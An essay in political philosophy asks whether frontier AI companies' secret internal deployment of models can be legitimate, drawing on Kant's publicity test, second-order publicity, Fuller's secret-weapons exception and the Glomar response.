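# Does legitimate decision-making about transformative AI require publicity?

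## What publicity means, and what is being kept from the public

In political philosophy, publicity means that something is openly known, or could be, by the people it affects. Immanuel Kant proposed in 1795 that a policy affecting other people's rights is wrong if announcing it would make it fail. Henry Sidgwick later argued that some acts are right only if they stay secret. In the twentieth century, John Rawls held that people must be able to know the principles that govern them. These arguments concerned states and moral theories, but they now bear on the few companies that build the most capable AI systems and know things about those systems that nobody else knows.

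Suppose one such company finishes training a model in March that is far better at finding software flaws than anything on sale. The company's engineers immediately start using it to write code, run experiments and help design the next model. A weaker version may go on sale in the autumn. The new model could find flaws in a hospital's software in an afternoon. If thieves copy the model, or it acts in ways its makers did not intend, the hospital's patients may be among those harmed. Neither the patients nor the hospital's managers know the model exists.

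The example is invented, but the situation is common. Every well-known AI model spends months inside the company before release, as AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) pointed out, and some may never be released. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only 20% expected public release. The sample is small, though the researchers are close to the work. Once a model is released, user complaints, independent tests and press coverage provide evidence about it, whether or not its maker likes it. None of this evidence exists for a model kept inside the company. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, conclude that governments and the public cannot reliably tell which systems companies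 run internally, what those systems can do, or whether staff follow the stated safety rules. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but those summaries are confidential.

### Internal use and transformative AI

Internal use means a developer's use of an AI model within the company before, or instead of, releasing it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define it almost the same way in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, limiting it to systems available "exclusively for the developing organization". Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) consider this too narrow in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* They count any model that a company assigns to "privileged tasks", such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can buy the same model. Their definition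 suits a regulator worried about accidents, but the narrower one works better for a question about public knowledge, because outsiders can at least test a model they can buy. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which, as Kwon and Casper explain, comply with any request. Such a version counts as internal even when the company sells a more guarded one.

Transformative AI is AI able to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The definition is based on effects, so a system could meet it without resembling a human mind. Stix and colleagues collected forecasts from the heads of leading AI companies for a related milestone, AI generally smarter than humans, and the dates ranged from 2026 to 2030. The scale matters to the argument about publicity because nobody could opt out of the industrial revolution, whereas an ordinary product mostly affects its buyers,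 who can refuse it. Much of the deciding also happens early, since a company that uses its best model to speed up its own research is already determining which systems will exist next year and how soon.

### Secrecy, privacy and transparency

Publicity is the opposite of secrecy. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) adopts the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele's definition of a secret as information that one party intentionally conceals from another. Because the concealment must be intentional, a developer that has never checked whether its model can help design a pathogen is not keeping a secret, even though the public knows no more than if the developer had hidden the answer.

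Privacy differs from secrecy. *Why states have no right to privacy* (Mokrosinska 2018) quotes the philosopher Sissela Bok's line that "a private garden need not be a secret garden". To call something private is to claim that it is nobody else's business, whether or not others can see it, and so that no explanation is owed. Mokrosinska gives the example of a stockbroker who ruins a client and then says the trades were a private matter. That defence fails because the broker was acting for the client and owes the client an explanation. Mokrosinska argues that, for the same reason, a democratic government can have no privacy against its own citizens, though it may still be entitled to some secrets. The argument fits AI companies less neatly than governments. Nobody at the hospital hired the company, so if it owes the patients an explanation, that duty must come from something other than a client's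 instructions.

Most people would now use the word "transparency". Bruno (2017), in *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, finds that it entered mainstream political talk only in the 1990s, and that earlier writers such as Kant and Jeremy Bentham discussed the same concerns under the name of publicity. Bruno objects that the newer word invites people to ask for more or less transparency, when they should ask what someone discloses, to whom, when and how. Transparency is mostly about disclosing things, while publicity is about what people can come to know, so a company can publish a two-hundred-page safety report that leaves the public knowing little more than before.

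### How public is public?

A matter can be public in a weak sense if anyone who cares to can find out about it, but this leaves open how hard finding out may be. According to *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, whether knowledge is accessible depends on what is practically feasible for a given person. Its example is quantum mechanics, which stays out of reach for a reader without the training, however many textbooks are in print. By that standard, a table of test scores in a technical appendix is public for specialists but not for patients.

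In a stronger sense, something is public only if it is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Celano, in *Publicity and the Rule of Law*, gives the example of a regime that sends each citizen its laws in a sealed envelope. Every citizen knows the law, but most of us would hesitate to call it public, because citizens don't know that everyone else knows it too. No large society literally meets the condition for common knowledge, and Celano settles for an approximate version.

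The extra layers matter because people often act only if they can count on others. If two people are separately told to shake hands, they cannot simply do it, because neither knows that the other has been told. Many people pay their taxes partly because they expect others to pay. Celano is writing about laws, but the point also applies to dangers that no one can meet alone. If the AI company sent every hospital manager in the country a confidential warning, each manager could patch their own hospital's software but could not count on the others to back a demand that the company change course.

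The most demanding sense of publicity is open debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), which takes this three-way division from the legal philosopher David Luban, points out that this sense is ambiguous. It could require only that a matter be fit for discussion, which excludes very little, or it could require that the policy win the discussion, in which case the result depends on which public is discussing it. A sensible middle reading is that people get to argue about a decision while the argument could still change it. Timing matters a great deal here. Pozen would still class a covert plot as a deep secret if the public heard of it right after it succeeded.

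### Could be announced, or has been announced

Those three senses concern actual publicity, meaning what people know or can find out. A policy meets the standard of hypothetical publicity if it could survive being announced, whether or not anyone ever announces it. Kant's test is hypothetical in this sense. He applied it to the maxim of an action, his word for the rule a person or government is acting on, including its purpose.

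A policy can pass the hypothetical publicity test without actually being public, or the reverse. Suppose a company holds back each new model for six months of safety testing but has never said so. The policy passes the test because the company could announce it tomorrow and lose nothing, but it has no actual publicity. A company that understates its model's abilities to regulators to avoid scrutiny has a policy that fails the test, because it works only while the regulators are unaware of it. A leak would make that policy public, though it would also soon end it.

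Hypothetical publicity appeals to anyone with something to protect, because it seems to let them keep secrets with a clear conscience. But the people who keep the secret also judge whether it passes the test. Luban's remedy, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to make it more likely that policies will actually face public scrutiny, which gives officials a reason to write policies that could withstand it.

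### Legitimacy, justice and good results

Legitimacy is the standing that makes a decision-maker's power rightful. It is easy to confuse with two other merits a decision can have.

Whether a decision is legitimate is a different question from whether it is correct, just or beneficial. If an elected town council holds hearings, votes and builds a bypass on the wrong side of town, its decision is mistaken but legitimate. Residents may campaign to reverse it, but they may not dig up the road. A guest at a birthday party who grabs the knife and cuts the cake into equal slices divides it justly but has no standing to do so. A stranger who breaks into a parked car and moves it uphill an hour before the street floods saves the car but had no right to touch it.

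The council has what political philosophers call "content-independent" authority, which the other two lack. Its decision binds because of who made it and how, whatever its merits. Mokrosinska traces the idea from Thomas Hobbes to H. L. A. Hart, who coined the phrase, and explains that it appeals because people disagree about what is just and need a way to settle on a common course without agreeing first.

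So a company cannot show that its secrecy is legitimate by pointing to the medicines its hidden model may discover, or even by showing that it spreads the risks fairly. Good results and just treatment do not establish its authority to decide. It also cannot claim that authority from an election, as the council can. Ownership and contract give a company authority over its own computers and staff. The dispute is over whether they also give it authority to impose a serious risk on strangers and to decide alone what those strangers may know about that risk.

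### Four things a company can withhold

"Keeping an AI model secret" can mean several different things, and they do not raise the same objections.

A company can withhold *access*, so that people know the model exists and roughly what it can do but cannot use it. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic did this with its Mythos model, publishing test results and reporting a leap in hacking ability before release. A company can also withhold *technical methods*, such as the training recipe or the details of a particular attack. The hospital's managers can start patching without either, as long as they know that models can now find such flaws.

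A company can also withhold *the fact that a capability exists*. Scheppele's distinction between shallow and deep secrets explains why this is worse. An employee who knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her, but not what was said, faces a shallow secret. She can ask, complain or look for another job. If she has no idea there was a meeting, the secret is deep, and she doesn't know there is anything to respond to. Pozen argues that the power of outsiders to criticise or correct a decision is then "not simply inhibited but nullified", and that decision-makers lose too, because people who don't know about a decision can't offer advice on it. Pozen is writing about governments, but his argument also applies to companies because it depends on what people can't do when they are kept ignorant, not on who keeps them ignorant.

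An AI capability can be a deep secret even if everybody assumes that AI companies have something better than what they have released. Hardly any secret is deep if it is described broadly enough, which Pozen calls the problem of specification. In the Second World War, Americans assumed that their government was developing weapons, but hardly any of them could have expected an atomic bomb. If the hospital knows only that a company probably has a better model, it has about as much warning as those Americans had.

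Finally, a company can withhold *its rule for deciding what to withhold*. The United States government classifies millions of documents, but it publishes the order that governs classification. This is second-order publicity: particular facts are kept secret under a public rule, so people who cannot see the facts can still debate the rule. Suppose instead that a company has an unwritten rule to announce dangerous capabilities except when an announcement might bring regulation. Many people would object to that rule, but they can't because they don't know it exists.

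Hidden capabilities and hidden rules are the hard cases because hiding them deprives people of the means to object as well as the information. There can also be a serious case for hiding capabilities. A company can restrict access and keep its methods secret while still warning people, but telling them that a capability exists may itself create the danger. Writers on the subject call this an information hazard, a risk of harm from the spread of true information. Small disclosures can let an adversary piece together the rest, and Charnock and colleagues worry that news of one company shifting its computing power to internal work could push its rivals to speed up. Pozen accepts the general point about adversaries but observes that it depends on the secret-keepers being the right people to judge which outcome is better.

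Good reasons for hiding the rule are harder to find. The political theorist Dennis Thompson has said that some policies fail if even the general rule becomes known, but Pozen notes that Thompson gives no examples, and supplies two himself. One is a plot to assassinate a foreign leader, which is an uncomfortable precedent for keeping rules secret. In the other, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention temporarily withholds news of a new virus for fear of causing panic, and decides how to respond by a process it has never disclosed. That case is closer to the AI company's, but the panic would come from news of the virus, and the agency could have published its process years earlier with little risk of alarming anyone.

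### The question in its strong and weaker forms

In its strong form, the claim that legitimacy requires publicity means that no secret policy is legitimate. The philosopher Christopher Kutz comes close to this view, arguing that citizens cannot authorise what they are not allowed to know about, so secret policies undercut a government's right to rule. Mokrosinska replies that authority never depended on citizens approving the content of each decision, so they can authorise a government to make some decisions in secret. This reply has force for an elected government running a secret AI programme, but much less for a private company, which has no such authority.

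The weaker forms each give up part of the demand:

- A policy may stay secret for a time, provided that the public learns of it while it can still hold someone responsible.
- Particular facts may stay secret, provided that the rule for keeping them secret is public.
- The public may remain uninformed, provided that evaluators, regulators or legislators know. This is limited disclosure.
- Nobody outside need know anything, provided that the policy could survive being announced.

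Defenders of esoteric morality reject even the last of these. They hold that a moral theory may be true though some people should not believe it or be taught it, and that secrecy can make right an act that would be wrong if done openly.

The weaker forms of publicity can't be neatly ranked from strict to lax. A company that briefs a regulator in confidence, under rules it has never published, satisfies limited disclosure but fails second-order publicity. If a company instead publishes a good rule about secrecy but lets no outsider check whether it follows the rule, it satisfies second-order publicity but not limited disclosure. The patients at the hospital might reasonably want to know which kind of company they are dealing with.

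## Kant's test of whether a policy could be announced and still work

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant sets out how states might end war for good. In the second appendix, he tries to show that politics and morality can agree. He sets aside the particular ways people and states treat one another and looks for what every claim to a right has in common. He concludes that anyone who claims a right must be able to claim it openly, because justice that has to stay hidden makes no sense.

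From this Kant draws his negative formula, that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong "if their maxim is incompatible with publicity". In a plainer version from his drafts, a maxim conflicts with public law if announcing it would make it impossible to act on. Novak (2025) takes this version from the Kant scholar K. R. Davis in *Kant's principle of publicity, global governance, and international negotiations*. Luban asks more bluntly: "Could I still get away with this" if people knew what I was doing and why?

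Kant calls the formula "transcendental". His translator Jonathan Bennett explains that we have to accept such a principle because justice would be impossible without it, even though we cannot derive it from anything more certain. The word also means that the test is hypothetical, so a ruler or a critic of the ruler can apply it in thought, without actually announcing the policy.

### Running the test

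Suppose a mayor has already decided to give a road contract to a cousin's firm but invites bids anyway. The decision affects the rights of the other bidders and of the residents who pay for the road, so the formula applies.

The test applies to the mayor's maxim, including its purpose: "I will invite bids so that the award to my cousin looks fair." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the test does not require that the mayor could disclose the act itself or the actual motives behind it, such as affection for the cousin. If everyone knew the maxim, other firms would stop bidding, and an award with only one bidder would not look fair, so announcing the maxim would defeat its purpose. Residents and anyone who might someday want public work would also object. The maxim is therefore wrong.

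The Kant scholar Gary Banham, in a series of posts that ends with *The Affirmative Principle of Publicity* (2009), finds two separate arguments here: that a maxim must be unjust if it can succeed only in secret, and that it must be unjust if everybody would necessarily oppose it. Kant combines them in a single sentence, but one can apply without the other. Surprise inspections of restaurant kitchens need some secrecy, though hardly anyone objects to them. A steep new tax can anger nearly the whole country and still raise money.

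Kant relies on universal opposition to explain why a policy's failure once announced is a sign of injustice. People may oppose a policy because it costs them money or because they dislike the party behind it. Such reasons differ from person to person, so they can explain why some people object but not why everyone must. If we can tell in advance, knowing nothing about the particular people, that all of them would resist, the cause must lie in the maxim. Kant thinks the only possible cause is an injustice that threatens everyone.

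"Everyone" can't be taken literally, since the mayor's cousin would welcome the maxim. The claim is plausible only if each person treats the maxim as a rule that other people could also use. Under that rule, the cousin would do badly if a different mayor favored a different relative.

### Kant's four examples

Kant, writing six years after the French Revolution began, takes rebellion as his first example. He grants that a tyrant has violated the people's rights and suffers no injustice in losing power, but he thinks the people still may not rebel, because of what they would have had to announce when they founded the state. If the founding contract had said that they would use force against the ruler in certain cases, they would have been claiming lawful power over him, and he would not have been the ruler. This would have defeated the purpose of the contract, which was to establish a ruler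 and so a state. The ruler, by contrast, can openly threaten to execute the leaders of any revolt, because his power is irresistible. Kant assumes this of every ruler, since a ruler without such power could not protect the people from one another.

Banham separates two arguments in this example. The first is that a people cannot consistently set up a final authority and also keep a right to overrule it by force. The second is that rebels who announced their plans would be crushed. That gives rebels a good reason to keep quiet, but it has no bearing on whether their cause is just.

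The consistency argument is better, but the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that it assumes both that there can be no state without a chief and that nobody counts as the chief if the people may sometimes use force against them. The second assumption is doubtful. Germany is still a state, even though its constitution has since 1968 openly given citizens a right to resist anyone trying to abolish the constitutional order if no other remedy is available.

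One historical case supports Kant. According to Silvestrini's *Weapon of Mass Distraction* (2026), Kant noticed in 1793 that the English revolutionaries of 1688 never claimed a right to depose James II. They drove him out and then pretended he had abdicated voluntarily. Kant thought they had no choice, because a constitution that openly included a right to depose the monarch would contradict itself.

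The other three examples concern relations between states. In one, a state has promised aid, money or a province to another state, and now its survival depends on getting out of the promise. Its ruler claims two roles. The ruler made the promise as sovereign, answering to nobody, but is also the state's highest official, who answers to the state and may release it from the promise. Kant replies that a state that announced this policy would find no allies, and that other states might even band together against it.

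Banham compares this with the false promise in Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). There Kant imagines everyone making promises they don't mean to keep, and concludes that promising would collapse. The test here is slightly different, because we imagine everyone knowing that one state acts on the maxim rather than everyone acting on it. The example serves Kant well because states are entitled to choose their allies, and they would avoid this one for exactly what is wrong with its maxim.

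The pre-emptive attack is a harder case. Suppose a neighbouring power has grown so large that it could crush any of the states around it. Kant says those states may not join forces and attack it before it has done them any harm. If they announced the policy, the large power would strike first, and it could easily break up their alliance by dividing its members.

This verdict seems to conflict with Kant's *Doctrine of Right*, published two years later. Zilber (2016), in *„Zum Geständnisse zu bringen“*, cites Oliver Eberl and Peter Niesen, who find in the *Doctrine of Right* a right to forestall a neighbour that arms first or grows threateningly large. That right belongs to the state of nature, where no common law binds states, while the examples in *Toward Perpetual Peace* assume that states have already made some compact to keep the peace. Kant may therefore be consistent, but if so, the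 announcement doesn't settle the matter, since the large power would strike first with or without a compact.

In the last example, a small state divides the territory of a larger one, which needs continuous territory to survive. Kant considers whether the larger state may absorb the smaller. He thinks it could not safely announce such a policy, because other small states would unite against it or rival powers would fight it for the small state. He adds that seizing even a small state may be a very great injustice.

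But the neighbours may do nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions Cuba and Chechnya as cases where a large state can expect nobody to intervene. Announcing the annexation would then not prevent it, so the policy would pass Kant's test. Banham tries to defend the verdict against annexation with another idea from the *Groundwork*. Some maxims could be universal rules, but nobody could rationally want everyone to follow them; Kant's example is never helping anyone. An announced policy of annexation would show every state that nothing guarantees its existence, and no state could want that. This is a decent argument against annexation, but it would apply equally if the large state kept its plans secret.

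### What overwhelming power does to the test

Kant says his principle is only negative, meaning that a maxim that fails the test is wrong but one that passes may be wrong too. He reasons that someone with "decisively superior power", as Banham translates it, has no need to hide an unjust plan. A mayor who rigs a contract for a cousin has to conceal it, but a dictator could announce it and still go ahead. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, this has the awkward consequence that the stronger a despot is, the more maxims can pass. The same would be true of an AI company that no regulator, rival or customer could stop.

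Banham partly answers this objection by arguing that if the strong can openly announce unjust plans to the weak, that shows there is no "rightful condition" between them, meaning no public law that binds them both. Kant thought this was normal between countries, and he wanted a federation of states to end it. On this reading, the test works properly only among parties who already share a public law.

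The defence is reasonable for relations between states, but it doesn't cover relations within one. Kant assumes that every state has a common law and a ruler with irresistible power. On that assumption, a ruler can announce almost any policy to the subjects without defeating its purpose. Yet Kant plainly meant the principle to restrain rulers, since he complains in the same appendix about a secretive politics that publicity would soon expose.

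A government that lacks such power can announce a maxim other than the one it acts on. In a 1797 essay, Kant accused Britain of this and called it "mendacious publicity". As Silvestrini reconstructs the charge, the British believed that Parliament limited their king. Kant thought the king controlled Parliament through his influence over its members, and that occasional public quarrels between king and Parliament served as sham proof of its independence. His evidence was that the king had waged many wars without asking for the people's consent. Kant considered this worse in one respect than ordinary despotism, because people who believe they already have a free constitution will not look for one.

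The negative formula applies to this case if we test the real maxim. "I will control Parliament while it appears to be free" would fail if announced. But an outsider who knows only the official version would test the wrong maxim, and it would pass. Kant's remedy was to let philosophers publish freely, so that rulers and subjects could compare what a government does with what it is entitled to do.

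### Policies that need publicity

Near the end of the appendix, Kant adds an affirmative formula, under which maxims that *need* publicity to succeed agree with both right and politics. Needing publicity is a much stronger condition than surviving it. The dictator's contract would survive an announcement but does not need one. A recall of contaminated baby food, by contrast, cannot work unless parents hear about it.

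Kant gives two reasons for the formula. If a policy can succeed only by being public, it must fit the aim that all members of the public share, which he takes to be happiness. And if it can succeed only by removing people's distrust, it must also respect their rights, since otherwise they would have good reason to stay distrustful. He gives no example, and he postpones further explanation to another occasion but never provides it.

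Banham rightly points out that the negative formula can never assure us that a policy is just, and therefore thinks this neglected formula is the more important of the two. But the negative formula identifies only some wrong policies and this one only some right ones, so neither covers the many policies that could survive publicity without needing it. Most tax rates and speed limits are probably in that group, along with the dictator's contract.

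Kant's formula also faces serious counterexamples, because taken literally it would count segregation and terror as right. Zilber quotes the scholar Klaus Blesenkemper, who argues that the authorities in a totalitarian state cannot carry out racial segregation unless everyone knows who may go where. Threats also work only if people know about them, so a ruler who plans to deter revolts by executing their leaders needs every possible rebel to hear of the plan.

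His remark about distrust suggests a solution. Segregation and threats work only if people know the policy, but people don't have to trust it, because force is enough. A food recall works only if parents believe the warning and act on it willingly. In Novak's summary, the philosopher Allen Wood similarly holds that a policy needs publicity when it needs the population's support and already fits everyone's ends. So the formula is defensible if it covers only policies that need publicity because they need willing cooperation. Even this version may be too generous, since a popular policy of robbing a minority could depend on the majority's willing cooperation.

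A drawback of the narrower reading is that it depends on whether people will actually cooperate, which is a question of fact that no experiment of pure reason can answer. Another Kant scholar, García-Marzá, objects for this reason that the affirmative formula may be inconsistent with the negative one. According to Novak, he thinks the affirmative formula requires the actual approval of a real public, while the negative one requires only that a maxim *could* be public. Bennett also doubts Kant's argument that the affirmative formula is transcendental because it refers only to the form of law and not to any facts about happiness. He replies that this feature does not make a principle transcendental, even though transcendental principles may well have it.

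### The public Kant has in mind

Nearly every difficulty so far depends on who is supposed to hear the announcement. Novak and the Stanford Encyclopedia both report Davis's reading, in which Kant means an ideal public of rational, disinterested people who care about the common good. This reading fits Kant's claim that we can know the opposition in advance, since no opinion poll could show that opposition is necessary. But Kant's examples are full of real states that have armies and pursue their own interests.

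If the test uses a real public, the result depends on that public's prejudices as well as its power. Eberl and Niesen point out that just maxims will then fail too. Zilber applies this to a state that plans to become a democracy while surrounded by monarchies, which might well have to hide its plan because the neighbouring kings would unite to stop it. This is more damaging than the problem of overwhelming power. Kant admitted that unjust maxims can pass the test, but he also wrote that an action is wrong if its maxim cannot be public, which implies that no just maxim can fail.

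An ideal public would not make that mistake, but it would not act on its judgments either. Disinterested judges approve or disapprove of a policy; they don't form alliances, send armies or refuse to bid for contracts. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that the idea of defeating a purpose no longer applies with an ideal public. The test is then whether rational people could accept the maxim as a rule for everyone, which is very close to the categorical imperative, Kant's general principle of morality. Several of the scholars in Novak's survey treat the publicity principle as a variant of it. We could then skip the announcement and apply the categorical imperative directly.

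Banham thinks the contrast between actual and ideal publics is too sharp. People who argue about politics already appeal to standards of fairness, however badly they keep to them, so in his view an ideal public is an actual one that applies its own standards consistently. Eberl and Niesen also look for a middle way, and would have a state ask whether its maxim could survive publication as a rule for any state that has treaties with others. The democratising state could then pass, because any state may reform itself without breaking a treaty. Zilber replies that every such generalisation moves the test away from real audiences and back into the thought experiment.

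Zilber also quotes a more practical suggestion from the philosopher Volker Gerhardt. Gerhardt thinks that the more firmly law binds people, within and between states, the more sensitive they become to a government whose aims contradict the law. If he is right, our trust in a real public's reaction should depend on where that public lives. An outcry in a country with working courts and a free press would be better evidence of injustice than an outcry among eighteenth-century kings.

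### Why a failed announcement might be a sign of injustice

Even if the public is tolerably fair-minded, it isn't obvious why a policy should be unjust because announcing it would ruin it. Kant doesn't argue for the principle at length and compares it to an axiom, certain but impossible to prove. Counterexamples are easy to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of police who plan to raid the local mafia on a particular day. The raid would fail if they published the date, but it is not unjust. Banham answers that the example works only because the maxim includes the date, and that a general announcement of raids might even make the mafia more cautious. How specifically to describe a maxim is a separate problem, and it matters most for secret acts done under public rules.

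Other counterexamples remain even when the maxim leaves out details like the date. Suppose a family hides refugees in the attic from soldiers who want to kill them. Their maxim, "we will hide people from those who would murder them", is general. But if they announced it in a country the soldiers control, the soldiers would search every attic. The family has done nothing wrong, and their plan needs secrecy because the soldiers are wicked.

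Luban revises the test to handle this case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, his version counts a plan's failure once announced as a sign of injustice only if whatever makes it fail rests at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. The soldiers' reasons are not justifiable, so the failure of the family's plan doesn't suggest that the plan is unjust. But the failure of the mayor's plan does suggest injustice, because the firms have a good reason to refuse to bid for the road. The Encyclopedia adds that if people distrust a doctrine merely because they want something simpler or less demanding, their distrust hardly matters to whether the doctrine is just.

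The repair seems open to a charge of circularity. The test was meant to show whether a policy is unjust, but to apply it we must now decide whether people would be justified in obstructing the policy. If their only justification is that the policy is unjust, we need to know the answer before we can apply the test.

The charge of circularity holds for some of Kant's examples but not others. We can say that states are entitled to choose their allies without first settling when a state may break a promise, so in that example the test gives real evidence. The same is true of small states that unite to defend themselves against annexation, although rival powers that only want the territory for themselves have no such justification. A large power that forestalls an announced attack can at least plead self-defence. Kant's argument against rebellion is circular, because a tyrant is justified in crushing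 an announced revolt only if subjects may never use force against their ruler, which is what Kant set out to prove.

So the repaired test is not circular when we can judge the opponents' reasons without first judging the policy, and we fairly often can. For example, it is usually easier to agree that a firm needn't waste money on a bid it cannot win than to agree on a theory of fair public spending. But the repaired test is neither easy to apply nor as certain as an axiom, as Kant had promised his test would be. It is closer to a method of inquiry, in which we list the people who would act against the policy if they knew of it and ask whether each would be within their rights.

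The words "at least in part" also create a problem. Suppose the police publish the date of the raid, and neighbours who are afraid of stray bullets warn the whole street. The raid then fails partly because of their reasonable fear, so a just raid does not pass the repaired test. Requiring that the *main* grounds be justifiable would help, but someone would then have to weigh the neighbours' fear against the gangsters' wish to escape.

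The repair also doesn't help people who are too weak to make a plan fail. A government might announce that it will flood a valley for a dam and pay the villagers nothing. The villagers would be justified in stopping it but unable to, so the plan would go ahead and pass the test. We could count justified opposition even when it can't succeed, but then the result would depend only on whether the villagers have a good objection, and they have one whether or not the government announces the dam.

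## Secret acts under publicly known rules

A just police raid on a mafia warehouse fails Kant's publicity test only if its maxim includes the date. Without the date, the maxim is something like "we will search places without warning when we suspect serious crime", which police forces openly admit.

This lets the raid pass the publicity test, but it also lets whoever describes the maxim determine the result. An officer who raids only the shops that refuse to pay him bribes could claim that his maxim is also to search places without warning.

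### How much detail belongs in the maxim

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Luban recognised that the more narrowly we describe a maxim, the more likely publicity is to defeat it. If we include every detail, the publicity test forbids even harmless secrets, such as where an army stores its weapons in peacetime. But a maxim as vague as "serve the public good" always passes, since anyone can announce it.

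The Encyclopedia's most troubling example concerns judges who aim to keep the peace, in a society where people accept rulings more readily if they think the aim is justice. The judges could not announce this, because people would stop believing them. But they could announce a broader maxim that officials may let people mistake one legitimate goal for another when this best serves the real goal. The Encyclopedia allows that the broader maxim may pass the publicity test, and adds that a maxim can pass and still lead to injustice. This concedes too much, because a woman who loses her house in a lawsuit because her opponent's friends were more likely to riot has a serious complaint, and the broader maxim omits the fact she would complain about.

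Her case suggests that the maxim can omit a detail if learning it would only give people a new opportunity to obstruct the policy, but must include it if learning it would give them a new reason to object. Knowing the date of the raid would help the gang escape without giving anyone a new reason to object, while knowing that the judges feared riots would give every litigant one. The distinction is not always clear. If the police chose the half-hour when children walk past the warehouse to school, the timing would give parents a good reason to object, and the maxim would need a clause about bystanders. Also, the people who have to guess what others would object to are usually the ones who want to keep the secret.

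### Publicity for the rule instead of the act

The usual answer is second-order publicity, which allows acts to be secret if the rule permitting them is public. Dennis Thompson and fellow political theorist Amy Gutmann discussed the idea in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), and Thompson returned to it in "Democratic Secrecy" (1999). Pozen uses Gutmann and Thompson's terms to describe laws that would permit "particular secrets", such as the name of an intelligence source, and forbid "general secrets" about the government's larger plans and goals.

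Thompson was concerned that officials can't ask the public to consent to a secret without revealing it. But people can approve a rule about secrecy in advance. As Pozen describes it, they first decide how much secrecy to permit, then live for a while without knowing how officials use that permission, and later judge the results. If officials apply the rule faithfully and face that judgment, Pozen considers the arrangement a victory for democracy, not just a concession to necessity.

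Mokrosinska (2018), in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, separates two arguments in Thompson's essay: that secrecy is permissible when it is necessary, and that it is permissible under a public rule. Either can hold without the other. An army may need to hide a retreat that no published rule covers, and a public rule may let a ministry hide routine expenses that it has no need to hide. Thompson thought the democratic values behind openness also supply some of the strongest arguments for keeping secrets. Mokrosinska replies that neither argument appeals to accountability, which is Thompson's reason for openness. Consent may connect the two arguments to democratic values, because Thompson also remarks that citizens might well agree to such policies if they had the chance.

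People can actually agree to a public rule, so their agreement to it counts for more than hypothetical agreement to a secret act. This limits how much legitimacy a private company can gain from second-order publicity, which means making the rules for secrecy public while the acts themselves stay secret. A company that publishes its secrecy policy only notifies voters, whereas a legislature that passes a secrecy law acts on their behalf.

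In the case of the raid, we can fairly easily separate what must be public from what may stay secret. People should know the rule, that police may search premises without warning, and the grounds for it, that suspects would otherwise flee or burn the evidence. They should also know who decides, ideally a magistrate and not the officer who wants the raid; when the secrecy ends, which for most raids is when the police enter; and who reviews the decision afterwards, such as a court that can throw out the evidence if the police lied to the magistrate. The address, the date and the informant's name may stay secret, the name perhaps permanently.

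Pitseys, in *Why the Deliberative Ideal Justifies Publicity*, adds that citizens should deliberate about whether to allow such an area of secrecy, either before or after officials create it. Deliberating beforehand is better, because otherwise officials use the rule while the public has no warning of it.

A rule can be published and still be little known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this is true in many countries of freedom-of-information laws, which let citizens request government records. It also considers an argument for keeping these laws obscure, which is that civil servants who know outsiders may read their files will stop writing things down. But this could hardly work for long, because civil servants have to answer the requests and would learn of the laws that way.

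Sweden has a more practical arrangement. As Pozen explains, government departments there keep an official register of the documents they produce. They can still refuse to release a document, but outsiders can see that it exists, and officials cannot get rid of it unnoticed.

### Fuller's secret weapons

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that laws have to be public, but he allowed an exception. In a passage from *The Morality of Law* (1964) that Benjamin (2017) quotes in *The Many Faces of Secrecy*, Fuller accepts that "grim necessity" may force a legislature to hide the details of a law funding research into a new weapon. But he cannot imagine an emergency that would justify hiding a law that creates a new crime or changes the requirements for a valid will.

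The difference is that people have to follow criminal laws and the requirements for a valid will, and they can't if only the government knows them. A research budget doesn't require ordinary citizens to do anything. In Benjamin's reading, Fuller allowed secrecy only temporarily and in exceptional cases, perhaps with the Manhattan Project in mind. Benjamin argues that secrecy has since become normal in the United States.

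Fuller's exception fits second-order publicity well, provided that citizens know their legislature funds secret weapons. But people can have a strong interest in a law that requires nothing of them. Pozen discusses an example from Gutmann and Thompson, the American government's radiation experiments on human subjects during the Second World War. The public knew about the war and expected the military to keep secrets, so the experiments arguably fell under a rule that everyone had accepted. Yet people who had accepted secret troop movements had no reason to expect secret experiments on human beings. "Secret weapons research" was too broad a description because it left out the use of human subjects, which would have given the public a new reason to object.

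### Neither confirm nor deny

An American agency that refuses to release a record must ordinarily admit that it has the record. Sometimes the admission alone would reveal the secret. In the 1970s the CIA received a request for records about the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship it had used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. Admitting that it had such records would have revealed the ship's connection to the CIA, as the ACLU of DC, a civil-liberties group, explains in *Connell v. CIA*. The agency would neither confirm nor deny having any, and lawyers have called this a "Glomar response" ever since.

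A Glomar reply works only if an agency also gives it when it has nothing to hide. If the CIA admitted to having no records whenever that was true, a refusal to answer would reveal that it had some. An opinion by the American appeals judge Patricia Millett (2025) concerned a request for records about the "unmasking" of 48 current and former members of the congressional intelligence committees. Unmasking means telling an official the name of an American whom an intelligence report leaves anonymous. All six agencies that received the request gave Glomar replies. Had they reported no records for 47 members and refused to answer about the last, people would have inferred that records existed for that member.

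According to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, the court confirmed that an agency need not search its files before it gives a Glomar reply. The same reasoning explains this rule, since the reply should be the same whatever a search would find.

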